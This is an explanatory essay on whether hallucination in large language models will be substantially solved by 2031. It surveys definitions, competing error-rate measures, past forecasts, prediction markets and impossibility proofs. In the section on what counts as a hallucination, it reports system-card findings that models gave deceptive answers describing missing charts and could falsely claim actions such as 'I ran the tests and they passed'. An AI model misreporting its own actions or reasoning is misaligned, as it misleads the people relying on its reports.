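# Whether hallucination in large language models will be solved within five years

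## What hallucination is and what it would mean to solve it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Models occasionally produce false statements, or descriptions of books or court cases that do not exist, in the same assured prose as true statements. This is commonly called hallucination. Experts were already arguing in 2023 about whether developers could ever eliminate it, and part of the argument has always been about what would count as eliminating it.

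### How fluent text comes to be false

To answer a question, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process doesn't include checking a record of facts unless the developer has attached a search engine or some other tool.

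Developers make such a model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting text from a vast collection. This produces a base model. During post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

The text used in pretraining isn't labeled true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that this does little harm where language follows rules. Spelling and closing brackets are regular, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no such pattern. The paper compares the task to sorting photographs of pets by the animals' dates of birth, which no algorithm could learn to do, however advanced. A model can learn the format of a date, so it can produce a wrong date in the correct format.

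*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, reports tests of this using facts about its first author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. They then asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and two also named the wrong university. An invented title like these is a fabrication, a hallucination of something that does not exist.

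The model should have abstained when asked for the birthday, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". To abstain at the right moments, it needs a usable measure of its own confidence. Researchers call a model calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that calibration worsened after post-training. Post-training is meant to make the model more reliable, but it can apparently make the model's confidence a worse guide to when it should abstain.

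### What counts as a hallucination

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". In medicine it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented details without intending to deceive. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard for the truth. In their view, even a model's true statements are true by accident. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that "hallucination" makes plain errors look like charming quirks.

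This dispute matters in practice because developers can detect and suppress false outputs only if the model produces them differently from true ones. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence of such a difference, since measurements of a model's internal activity help to predict whether its answer is right. "Indifferent" may therefore be too strong, at least as a description of the mechanism. In any case, nearly all measurements of the problem use the word "hallucination", which is most plainly defined as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

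Error is the wider category. A misspelt greeting or a program that crashes is an error, and neither asserts anything false about the world. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as the subset of errors that are plausible falsehoods. The border is a little untidy, since they also include miscounting: asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials running. (There is one.)

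Outdated knowledge has a different cause. A model that names last year's prime minister may be repeating what was correct when its training text was written, not inventing an answer. A grader using today's answer still marks the reply wrong, and a user who wanted today's answer is still misinformed, so the distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for scoring.

Deception is harder to separate from hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model, defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. Many people would call a description of a missing chart a hallucination, and OpenAI uses the verb "hallucinate"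 in the same passage. Yet the card covers hallucination and deception in separate chapters, as does the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If OpenAI reports a lower hallucination rate, that rate therefore may not count false reports about the model's own actions, such as "I ran the tests and they passed".

Whether a statement is a hallucination also depends on what it is checked against. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from memory, without search or documents, and its answer is checked against the facts about the world. When a user supplies a document, the answer is checked against that document. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls these two standards factuality and faithfulness. In his example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claims that the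 regulator rejected it. A summary that copies its source's mistake is faithful but false, while one that adds a true fact from elsewhere is factual but unfaithful. The added fact lacks grounding, which means support in a source that the system was given or has found.

### Counting the same mistakes

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). If the right figure is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct. From these four counts one can build three different error rates:

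- Error rate per question = i / (c + p + i + a)
- Error rate per attempted answer = i / (c + p + i)
- Omniscience hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The last is Artificial Analysis's own measure. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

If a model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 35, the same five mistakes can be reported as three different error rates. The rate is 5% of all questions, 7.7% of the 65 questions it attempted, and 12.5% on the Omniscience measure, which counts only the 40 questions it did not answer correctly.

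The gaps are often wider in practice. The table compares this example with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions. The counts for the two models come from OpenAI, and the last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Right | Wrong (rate per question) | Abstained | Wrong per attempted answer | Wrong by the Omniscience formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
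| Worked example | 60% | 5% | 35% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

These results could support either a favourable or a sceptical account of the newer model. It made about two thirds fewer errors per question than the older model, but almost entirely by abstaining, since it also got slightly fewer questions right. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

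Long answers need other units because they can mix true and false claims. A biography, for example, may contain thirty claims, two of them false. The error rate per claim is the number of false claims divided by the number of factual claims checked. The error rate per response is the share of responses with at least one false claim or, in some tests, at least one serious false claim. This second rate can be high even when the first is low. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being false, a response with twenty claims would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.99²⁰).

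In practice, errors are not spread evenly across responses. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses had a major incorrect claim. With roughly nine claims per response, about 70% of responses would contain an error if errors were independent. The gap is partly because the 22.0% excludes responses with only minor errors, and probably partly because errors cluster in a few bad responses. The older GPT-4o did slightly worse than o3 per claim, at 12.9%, but slightly better per response, at 20.6%. These differences are small enough to be noise, but the two models rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

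This matters mostly because different measures share the name "hallucination rate", so a percentage means little unless its unit is stated. OpenAI has used the term for the share of questions answered wrongly, the share of claims that are wrong and, in the Astra card, the share of responses containing any error. Artificial Analysis uses it for its own formula.

### Four meanings of "solved"

In the strictest sense, solving hallucination means that the system makes no false statement on any input. Mathematicians who prove that hallucination is inevitable use a standard close to this. In the formal definition that Cossio summarises, a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, its output differs from the correct one on at least one of infinitely many possible inputs. The creator of *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, a question on the prediction market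 Manifold, set a standard nearly as strict, saying that one prompt he could copy to elicit a hallucination would count against a fix.

A more ordinary meaning of "solved" is that false statements become very rare in normal use, as failures of lifts or bank transfers are. Testing for this requires a target rate, a unit to count and a fair sample of what people ask. It is easy to get the sample wrong. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and it warns that the resulting rates should be far higher than in everyday use. Benchmarks can also contain errors. *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates an error rate of about 3% in its dataset, which makes it hard to measure very low hallucination rates with that benchmark.

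Others would settle for a system that makes no more errors than a careful professional doing the same work. Several commenters on the Manifold question reasonably argued for this standard because people misremember things too. The comparison has to be fair. Jackson and colleagues wrote questions across 42 topics that only an expert in the relevant field would be expected to answer, and no single professional would do well on them from memory. But a professional would also look things up, and would usually know which questions were outside her field. A system that met this standard could therefore make occasional mistakes, but it should rarely bluff.

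Finally, solving hallucination could mean that errors remain but come with a reliable warning. OpenAI leans towards this idea. It says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. A model can also warn the reader by giving a less specific answer. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a correct and useful reply about Kalai's birthday. For this to count as a solution, the warnings have to appear on wrong answers and mostly not on right ones, so a disclaimer under every reply would not qualify.

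A model that never answered a question would meet most of these standards. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else. On the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Any sensible definition of "solved" must therefore set a minimum for coverage, the share of questions that the system answers instead of abstaining.

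Two Manifold users discussed how often a system must answer to be useful. One thought a system that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% and otherwise abstains would be more useful than one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. Over a thousand questions, the first system would give one wrong answer and leave 199 questions unanswered, while the second would answer them all and get ten wrong. The other user agreed in principle but replied that a system answering only 80% of questions would be confined to trivial ones.

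The cautious system does far better on the Omniscience hallucination rate, at 0.5% against 100% for the bold one, which never abstains and so gets wrong every question it fails to get right. The bold system does better on the Omniscience Index, 98 to 79.9. Which system is better depends on how serious a mistake is. If a right answer scores one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus *k*, then per hundred questions the cautious system scores 80 − 0.1*k* and the bold one 99 − *k*. Their scores are equal when *k* is about 21. The bold system is therefore better for settling a bet, but the cautious one is better for checking a drug dose, where one wrong answer can easily outweigh twenty-one right ones.

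The forecast is about *substantial* elimination, which allows a few exceptions. The natural standard is therefore a very low rate of hallucination in ordinary use, with the model still answering a useful share of questions, rather than no false statement on any input. Two weaker claims could come true earlier: that models are as accurate as professionals, and that they reliably warn users when an answer may be wrong.

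Whether hallucination counts as solved also depends on what is tested. Omniscience tests the model alone, with no tools. ChatGPT searches the web by default, but many programs that call the same model through OpenAI's API do not, so OpenAI reported GPT-5's error rates both with and without browsing. It is fairer to base the forecast on the whole product as people ordinarily use it, including search, because its false statements are the ones that reach people who may act on them. Closed-book scores are still evidence about the model itself and about what happens when search finds nothing. The forecast runs from December 2026 to the end of 2031, and a product has to meet the standard in that period, so a laboratory demonstration or a promise for the next release would not be enough.

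## Predictions and prediction markets

People have been predicting when hallucination will end since at least June 2023. Several of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked, but most were so vague that whether they came true depends on what the speaker meant.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In June 2023, a computer scientist at a university in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about hallucination. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, reports that Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these". That would have been between December 2024 and June 2025.

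People were still talking about hallucination. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, an article on OpenAI's 2025 research into the causes, calls the problem "stubbornly hard to fix". The other half of Altman's forecast was more accurate. By March 2025 some leading models had hallucination rates under 2% on a well-known leaderboard for document summaries, according to TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT but that's not the end of our AI problems*. But OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong on three in four of SimpleQA's closed-book questions. Altman didn't specify a measure, so he was arguably right about summaries, but there is much less evidence that he was right about answers from memory.

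Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, made a bolder prediction on X in the same month. *AI gets accurate*, by the news executive Gordon Crovitz, quotes him as predicting that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, offered him a $25,000 bet. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. A forum post collecting Suleyman's statements, *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*, also records that he clarified the prediction.

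If a 20% error rate is allowed, the result depends on whether errors are counted per claim, per response or per question. By OpenAI's figures, about 13% of o3's claims with browsing are wrong, which is within the allowance, but 22% of its responses contain a major error, which is slightly over. gpt-5-thinking-mini also exceeds the allowance, getting 26% of SimpleQA questions wrong. If "largely eliminated" means, as it ordinarily does, that users rarely meet a false statement, Suleyman was wrong by all three measures. Marcus objected at the time that nobody could accept a 20% error rate in news or medical information.

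Crovitz predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. His main reason was that AI companies sell to businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information, whereas social media companies can profit from false stories that hold people's attention. He also pointed to Microsoft's Copilot, which gave better answers about the news once it had access to reliability ratings and a catalogue of known false claims, both from NewsGuard, the company he helps to run.

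Almost any improvement would satisfy the phrase "begin to stop". Crovitz's starting figure also measures something slightly different from hallucination. NewsGuard had found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard spread false news claims from its database 80% to 98% of the time, but a model that repeats an existing falsehood has not necessarily invented anything. His point about incentives is a good reason to expect companies to try hard to fix hallucination, but it doesn't show whether they would succeed by a given date.

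Some customers don't want hallucinations fixed. Shane Orlick, president of the marketing-software company Jasper, told O'Brien that they were "an added bonus" for clients looking for new angles.

Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, gave the clearest deadline. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, reports that Habib answered "Within a year" when pressed at a conference in April 2024 on how long a solution would take. He reasoned that base models are already well calibrated, so developers only have to preserve that calibration through post-training. The headline's "solvable" is a little weaker than "solved", since researchers might know how to fix hallucination before any product has the fix.

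Habib expected developers to have hallucination under control by April 2025. A month earlier, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, published a report on the state of the field. In its chapter on factuality, AAAI (2025) described the problem as "far from solved". It noted that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly. That figure alone doesn't prove that the models hallucinated, because they could have abstained on the rest.

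The shortest predicted deadline was three months. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Generative AI's Most Prominent Skeptic Doubles Down*, Marcus says that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered in 2023 to bet him "any amount of money" that hallucinations would go away in that time, but wouldn't take the bet when Marcus proposed $100,000. Suleyman had not replied to the $25,000 offer when Marcus described it on X. Both stories rest on Marcus's word, so they are better evidence of his confidence than of the other men's doubts. A bet would at least have required both sides to agree on a definition.

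None of these forecasts looked more than about two and a half years ahead, and most came from people who were selling AI or related products. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether hallucination will be solved by 2031. It does count against the reasons the forecasters gave, because strong commercial incentives and well-calibrated base models both existed in 2023 and were not enough to produce a fix in a year or two.

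### Forecasts that are still open

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in November 2024 (date from ITC.ua, 2024) that a solution to hallucination was "several years away" and would need more and more computation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. He described three uses for that computation: initial training, post-training, and letting the model work through a problem step by step before it answers.

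Less than fifteen months later, Huang told CNBC, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating," as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*. The interview took place on 6 February 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026), and was mainly about the huge sums Nvidia's customers were spending on data centres. Results on HalluHard, a benchmark that includes tests with web search, contradict the literal claim. The Decoder allows that Huang may have meant "significantly less", which would be much easier to defend.

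The Decoder also suggests that if hallucination were solved, companies could automate legal advice and release AI-written code without human review. This is too demanding as a test of hallucination alone, because code can fail without asserting anything false. But if users stopped routinely checking citations and factual claims, that would be good evidence that they no longer encountered false ones.

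Huang's older estimate is more useful. "Several years" from November 2024 could easily mean 2028 or 2030, so the forecast could still prove correct, and it falls within the period to the end of 2031.

In the TechRadar article, Lance Ulanoff expected hallucination rates "well below 1%" in "the not-too-distant future", based on the speed of AI progress and the summary leaderboard. His own small test, in which he asked several chatbots for his work history, was less encouraging. Although that history is on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly listed a job at TechRepublic, and DeepSeek and Claude had him working at Mashable years after he left. Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes but gave fewer details. A low error rate on summaries of a supplied document does not carry over to questions like this, and a model can lower its error rate by saying less.

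The usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, expects continued improvement because larger models hallucinate less. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, apparently Marcus, defends nearly the opposite claim, first made in 2022, that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucination. Both could be right, because the rate can fall as models grow without ever reaching an acceptable level. The 2022 claim is also getting hard to test. Developers now combine scale with search, post-training and step-by-step reasoning, so if hallucination does become rare, the commenter can reasonably say that scale alone did not solve it.

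### The claim that no fix is possible

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." In her view, a language model always makes things up because it only produces likely strings of words, and when the result is true, "that is by chance". Her argument is close to the one for calling model output "bullshit". The evidence that a model's confidence can track its accuracy counts against both arguments.

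Bender's conclusion could still be correct. If fixing the problem means that a model never makes a false statement, some developers agree with her. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that "there will be some rate" at which a model predicts the next word inaccurately. But if it means making false statements rare in ordinary use, Bender's argument needs another premise about how low the rate can go, and she doesn't give one.

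Later versions of the argument have the same gap. eDiscovery Today's *Probability That Hallucinations Will Go Away* (2026) argues that developers cannot fully patch hallucinations, because the process that lets a model write essays also lets it produce false information. That would be true even of a model that made one false statement in a million, so it does not show that hallucinations will remain common.

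Bender's other prediction is easier to test. She said that even if developers tune models to be right more often, the remaining failures will probably be in obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. Three years later, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which tools may be hallucinating less but users miss errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries. This is a reporter's impression, not a measurement, but if it is accurate, a falling error rate overstates the progress because people are more likely to believe each remaining error.

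### What researchers expect

In the AAAI report's survey of AI researchers, around 60% disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. The survey as a whole had 475 respondents, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

This result does not imply a 40% chance of success. "Soon" has no date, so someone who expected a fix in 2030 could have answered either way. The figure also combines factuality with trustworthiness, a broader idea that 59% of respondents considered ill-defined. The researchers also answered before GPT-5 existed.

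When asked how to improve factuality, 73% of respondents rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. This suggests many doubted that better training of existing designs would be enough. Some respondents wanted researchers to stop talking about "solving" factuality and concentrate on reducing risk.

Opinion had not obviously changed by mid-2026. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) introduces a video in which three researchers discuss the same chapter, and lists among its topics why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem". This notice for a video is weak evidence and contains no forecast, but it presents the problem as open five months after Huang's interview.

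### Prices on Manifold

Manifold is a website where people bet play money, called mana and written Ṁ, on questions that other users write. A "yes" share pays out if the answer turns out to be yes, so its price serves as a rough probability. The person who wrote the question usually judges the outcome.

The busiest of these markets on hallucination, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, took its wording from Bender's remark to O'Brien and had attracted 708 traders by November 2025. An early trade moved the price from 33% to 31%. The price had fallen to 5% by June 2025 and was 8% in November, and a related Manifold page showed 10% in December.

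The market's creator set a rule that a single copied prompt could rule out a fix. He also counted the whole product, so a version of ChatGPT that combined a language model with other components could qualify. He wrote that the answer should be yes if OpenAI claimed 99% fewer hallucinations, or if a reputable article reported a reduction of at least 95%. A trader asked whether the comparison was with GPT-4 at its release, GPT-3.5 or the previous model.

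These rules can give opposite answers. If the older model gets 20% of claims wrong, a 95% reduction brings that down to 1%, which should mean yes. But someone who tried a hundred prompts, each with an independent 1% chance of a false answer, would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one false answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the creator could reproduce that failure with the same prompt, the answer would be no.

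Under the copied-prompt rule, the problem was clearly not fixed by the end of 2025, because Kalai and colleagues had published a suitable prompt that year, a request for Kalai's birthday. There is no definite answer under the 95% rule without a baseline.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a Manifold question that comes closer to testing for substantial elimination, *SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems*. It covers state-of-the-art (SOTA) systems on 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2030. "Regularly" means often enough that "it matters". Citing a nonexistent book counts but an ordinary mistake doesn't, so the question is mostly about fabrication. It resolves by good benchmarks if they exist, and otherwise by the opinion of the research community.

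Manifold's *AI honesty #1* is an even narrower market on whether by 2027 there will be AI that doesn't "hallucinate random nonsense", such as insisting that a user said something she didn't. It resolves yes if the creator's "subjective impression" is that models basically no longer do this, or if they do very well on a reasonable benchmark. A model that avoids nonsense but is otherwise behind the best systems won't count.

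A fourth market concerns errors more generally. To resolve yes, Manifold's *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* requires three very obvious questions that an average teenager could answer and a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. A chatbot could answer such questions correctly and still hallucinate, for example by inventing court cases.

The table turns all the prices the same way round, so that a higher figure is always better news.

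| Market | What "yes" would mean here | Chance | Date of price | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Hallucination fixed | 8% | November 2025 | 708 | Ṁ240,000 |
| Carlini, January 2027 | No longer regular | 39% | April 2025 | 6 | Ṁ54 in total |
| Carlini, January 2030 | No longer regular | 58% | April 2025 | 6 | Ṁ54 in total |
| AI honesty, 2027 | No random nonsense | 40% | March 2026 | 44 | Ṁ7,388 |
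| Marcus, 2028 | No egregious errors | 57% | October 2025 | 353 | Ṁ130,000 |

At the two Carlini prices, traders gave a 61% chance that the problem would remain in January 2027 and a 42% chance that it would remain in January 2030. If a solved problem stays solved, a problem that remains in January 2027 has an implied 31% chance (1 − 42/61) of being solved in the next three years, or about 12% a year. At the same pace, its chance of being solved by January 2032 would be about 46%.

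This estimate comes from only six people. The Carlini market had seen Ṁ54 of trading, on a site that offered newcomers Ṁ1,000, so any one of them could have moved the price a long way. The estimate is useful only as a check on intuition. Even fairly hopeful prices imply a roughly even chance of solving, by the end of 2031, a narrower problem than hallucination as a whole.

### Why the larger markets are also weak evidence

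More traders help, but Manifold's traders use play money, called mana. A real-money market pays people to find and correct a bad price. On Manifold the reward is mostly reputation and amusement, and prices can move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. One trader in the honesty market sold a stake in "no" because Manifold was about to cut the value of mana by 90% in May 2024. Selling "no" raises the apparent chance of a fix, but he had not changed his mind about hallucination.

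The last weeks of the 2025 market look odd for the same reason. The price rose from 8% to 10% when it should have drifted towards zero, since the problem was unfixed and time was running out. Anyone sure of a "no" could have paid Ṁ90 for a return of Ṁ100 within weeks, a profit of 11%. Either few people bothered to trade or they were unsure how the creator would apply his rules. Either way, the 10% was probably not an estimate of technical progress.

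Doubt about how the creator will rule affects the longer markets too. In the honesty market, a trader remarked that people "hallucinate" all the time, and the creator answered that the people he knew didn't do it very often. Another trader disagreed, and later described a house painter who confirmed every colour in writing and again by phone because people so often say red when they mean blue. The creator wanted models to match humans at remembering a conversation and beat them on easily searchable facts. These standards are sensible, but traders had to ask for them in the comments, so anyone who traded before he answered did so without knowing what the question required.

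## Proofs that no model can be right about everything

Bender's claim that hallucination "isn't fixable" was informal. Since 2024, several researchers have tried to prove similar claims mathematically. The core mathematics is mostly standard, but its implications for the next five years are less clear, because the best-known proof covers every question anyone could type, including questions nobody will ever ask.

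### A world with one right answer to everything

Truth in the real world is hard to define, so *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a simpler "formal world," in which every finite string of text has exactly one correct output. The ground truth is a function *f* that gives the correct output *f*(*s*) for each string *s*. If *s* asks whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, *f*(*s*) might be "Fish." Both *f* and the model must be computable, which means that a program can produce the output for any input in finite time.

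The model learns from examples of strings with their correct outputs. There is no limit on how many examples it gets, so it has a great advantage over any real model. Let *h*[*i*] be the model after *i* examples. Xu and colleagues define the model as hallucinating, with respect to *f*, if

for every *i* there is some *s* such that *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

This is the strict standard that Cossio summarises: one wrong string is enough, however long training lasts.

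### The diagonal argument

The proof uses a technique that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for each stage of each model's training, a column for each question, and an answer in every cell. The proof then defines a truth that contradicts every answer on the diagonal, shown here in bold.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
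|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 7 | **5** |
| First truth | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Second truth | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first truth, the correct answer to each question is the bold number plus one. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. The real table never ends, but the same rule applies to every row, so every model on the list is wrong about something. More training doesn't prevent this, because the better-trained model is also a row in the table.

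The second truth makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. Its answer to question n is the smallest positive whole number that none of the first n models gave to that question. For question 3, models 1 to 3 answered 1, 1 and 5, so the truth is 2. Model 1 is therefore wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second onwards, and so on.

This argument works for any list of models that a program could generate. Xu and colleagues say that such a list covers all existing language models, because the models' running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. The argument also works for any single computable model, because its stages of training form a list of their own. The model's design and prompts make no difference. Asking the model to check its own work makes no difference either, because a model that checks itself is still computable.

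### Which questions, and how often

The proof sets the correct answers after the models have given theirs. The correct answer to question 1 is 5 only because model 1 said 4. The truth function *f* is also computable, so a program that computes it gets every answer right, but that program isn't on the list. Xu and colleagues have therefore proved that no model is right in every possible world, but not that every model is wrong in ours.

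They close this gap by saying that the formal world is part of the real one. This works only if the real world contains questions like those in the construction, and it does contain a few. Suppose a model must reply yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either reply is wrong, because giving it makes the other one correct. No advance in AI will let a model answer this question correctly, but nobody needs the answer.

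Xu and colleagues also list more useful tasks that take too long to compute. One is to write out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are about a million such strings when *n* is 20 and more than 10³⁰ when *n* is 100, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially must fail at some length. Another is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Such a model must also fail on some of these lists if P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven. These limits apply as inputs grow. They don't stop a model from answering short cases correctly, or from replying that a long case is too big.

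These proofs do not give an error rate. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) defines "hallucination risk" as the probability that a model hallucinates on a random question of the kind one cares about. The diagonal argument is compatible with almost any value of that risk. For example, the theorem would still be true if a model made errors only on prompts too long for a chatbot to accept.

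The theorem also doesn't explain the errors people complain about. Looking up Adam Kalai's birthday takes almost no computation, yet DeepSeek-V3 got it wrong three times. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for mistakes on problems a model is computationally able to solve.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many questions, but its users would encounter an error only about once in a million questions (1/2²⁰).

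Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They first prove a slightly stronger version of the diagonal result, in which there is a single truth for which every computable model hallucinates. They then show that a training procedure exists that, given enough data, almost certainly brings the probability of hallucination below any target above zero. This holds whatever the truth is, provided that the training answers are all acceptable and the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions.

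Their proof uses a deliberately crude program called Rote Memorizer. It stores every question in the training data with its answer, and returns a blank for anything else. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question people ask. It can't succeed just by returning blanks, because a blank counts as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer.

The amount of data required is impractical because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space already allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid exponential growth if it assumes nothing about language. With too little data, there is always some ground truth and some set of questions for which the expected error rate is at least one half.

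They don't take this as a forecast for real models, which can exploit the patterns in language. Those patterns help with spelling and grammar but much less with birthdays, where statistical lower bounds from rare facts apply. The theorem also assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of questions. Someone searching for a prompt that makes the model fail, as the rules of the Manifold market for 2025 allowed, is asking questions from a different distribution.

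So the paper removes one reason to think hallucination must remain common, but gives little reason to expect developers to make it rare by 2031.

### From "inevitable" to "not by 2031"

If "solved" means no false statement on any input, the diagonal argument proves that hallucination can't be solved, by 2031 or ever, in a system that has to answer everything.

If "solved" means that false statements are very rare in normal use, the argument does not affect the forecast. Cossio concludes from the proof that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination rather than eliminate it. This is sensible advice, but most people would call the problem solved if hallucination became rare enough.

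The proofs also don't show that a model will do worse than a careful professional. If a computer could in principle simulate her reasoning, the same construction produces a truth that she gets wrong infinitely often, so the limit applies to her too.

The last view is that errors may remain as long as the system reliably warns about them. The original theorem is less clear here. Read literally, its definition counts "I don't know" as a wrong output unless *f* gives the same words. But Xu and colleagues say in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that once a model answers any question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world. This is true, but the answer may still be right in our world.

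### How much a system can safely answer

A system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so the useful question is how many answers it can give without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies this for yes-or-no questions. The system replies "yes", "no" or "abstain", and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination. A system is *sound* if it never hallucinates, and it *covers* a set of questions if it answers "yes" or "no" to every question in the set.

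Yes-or-no questions can be put into two groups, A, where the right answer is yes, and B, where it is no. Some questions may be in neither group. If a sound system covers both groups, the questions it answers yes to include all of A and none of B. In Imamura's terms, they *separate* A from B. So if no program can separate the two groups, no program can be a sound system that covers both.

Logicians have known for decades that such inseparable groups exist. A standard example uses programs that take a program's code as input. Let A be the programs that print 0 when given their own code, and B those that print 1. The rest print something else or run forever. Suppose an AI system always replies, answering yes for every program in A and no for every program in B, though it may abstain on the rest. A programmer could then write a program D that passes its input to the system, prints 1 if the system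 answers yes, and prints 0 otherwise.

If D is given its own code and the system says yes about D, then D prints 1 and belongs to B, so the answer should have been no. If the system says no or abstains, D prints 0 and belongs to A, so the answer should have been yes. The system fails either way, so it can't exist. This is the diagonal argument again, except that abstaining no longer avoids failure.

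Imamura's own example comes from mathematics. In a consistent formal theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, some sentences are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. No system can always answer yes to the first kind, no to the second, and abstain on the third, because there is no general way to tell which sentences are of the third kind. A system can search for a proof or a refutation, but if it hasn't found one after a million steps, one may still exist further on. A system that could search forever without replying would eventually settle every provable or refutable sentence, but one that must reply at some point has to give up on some of them.

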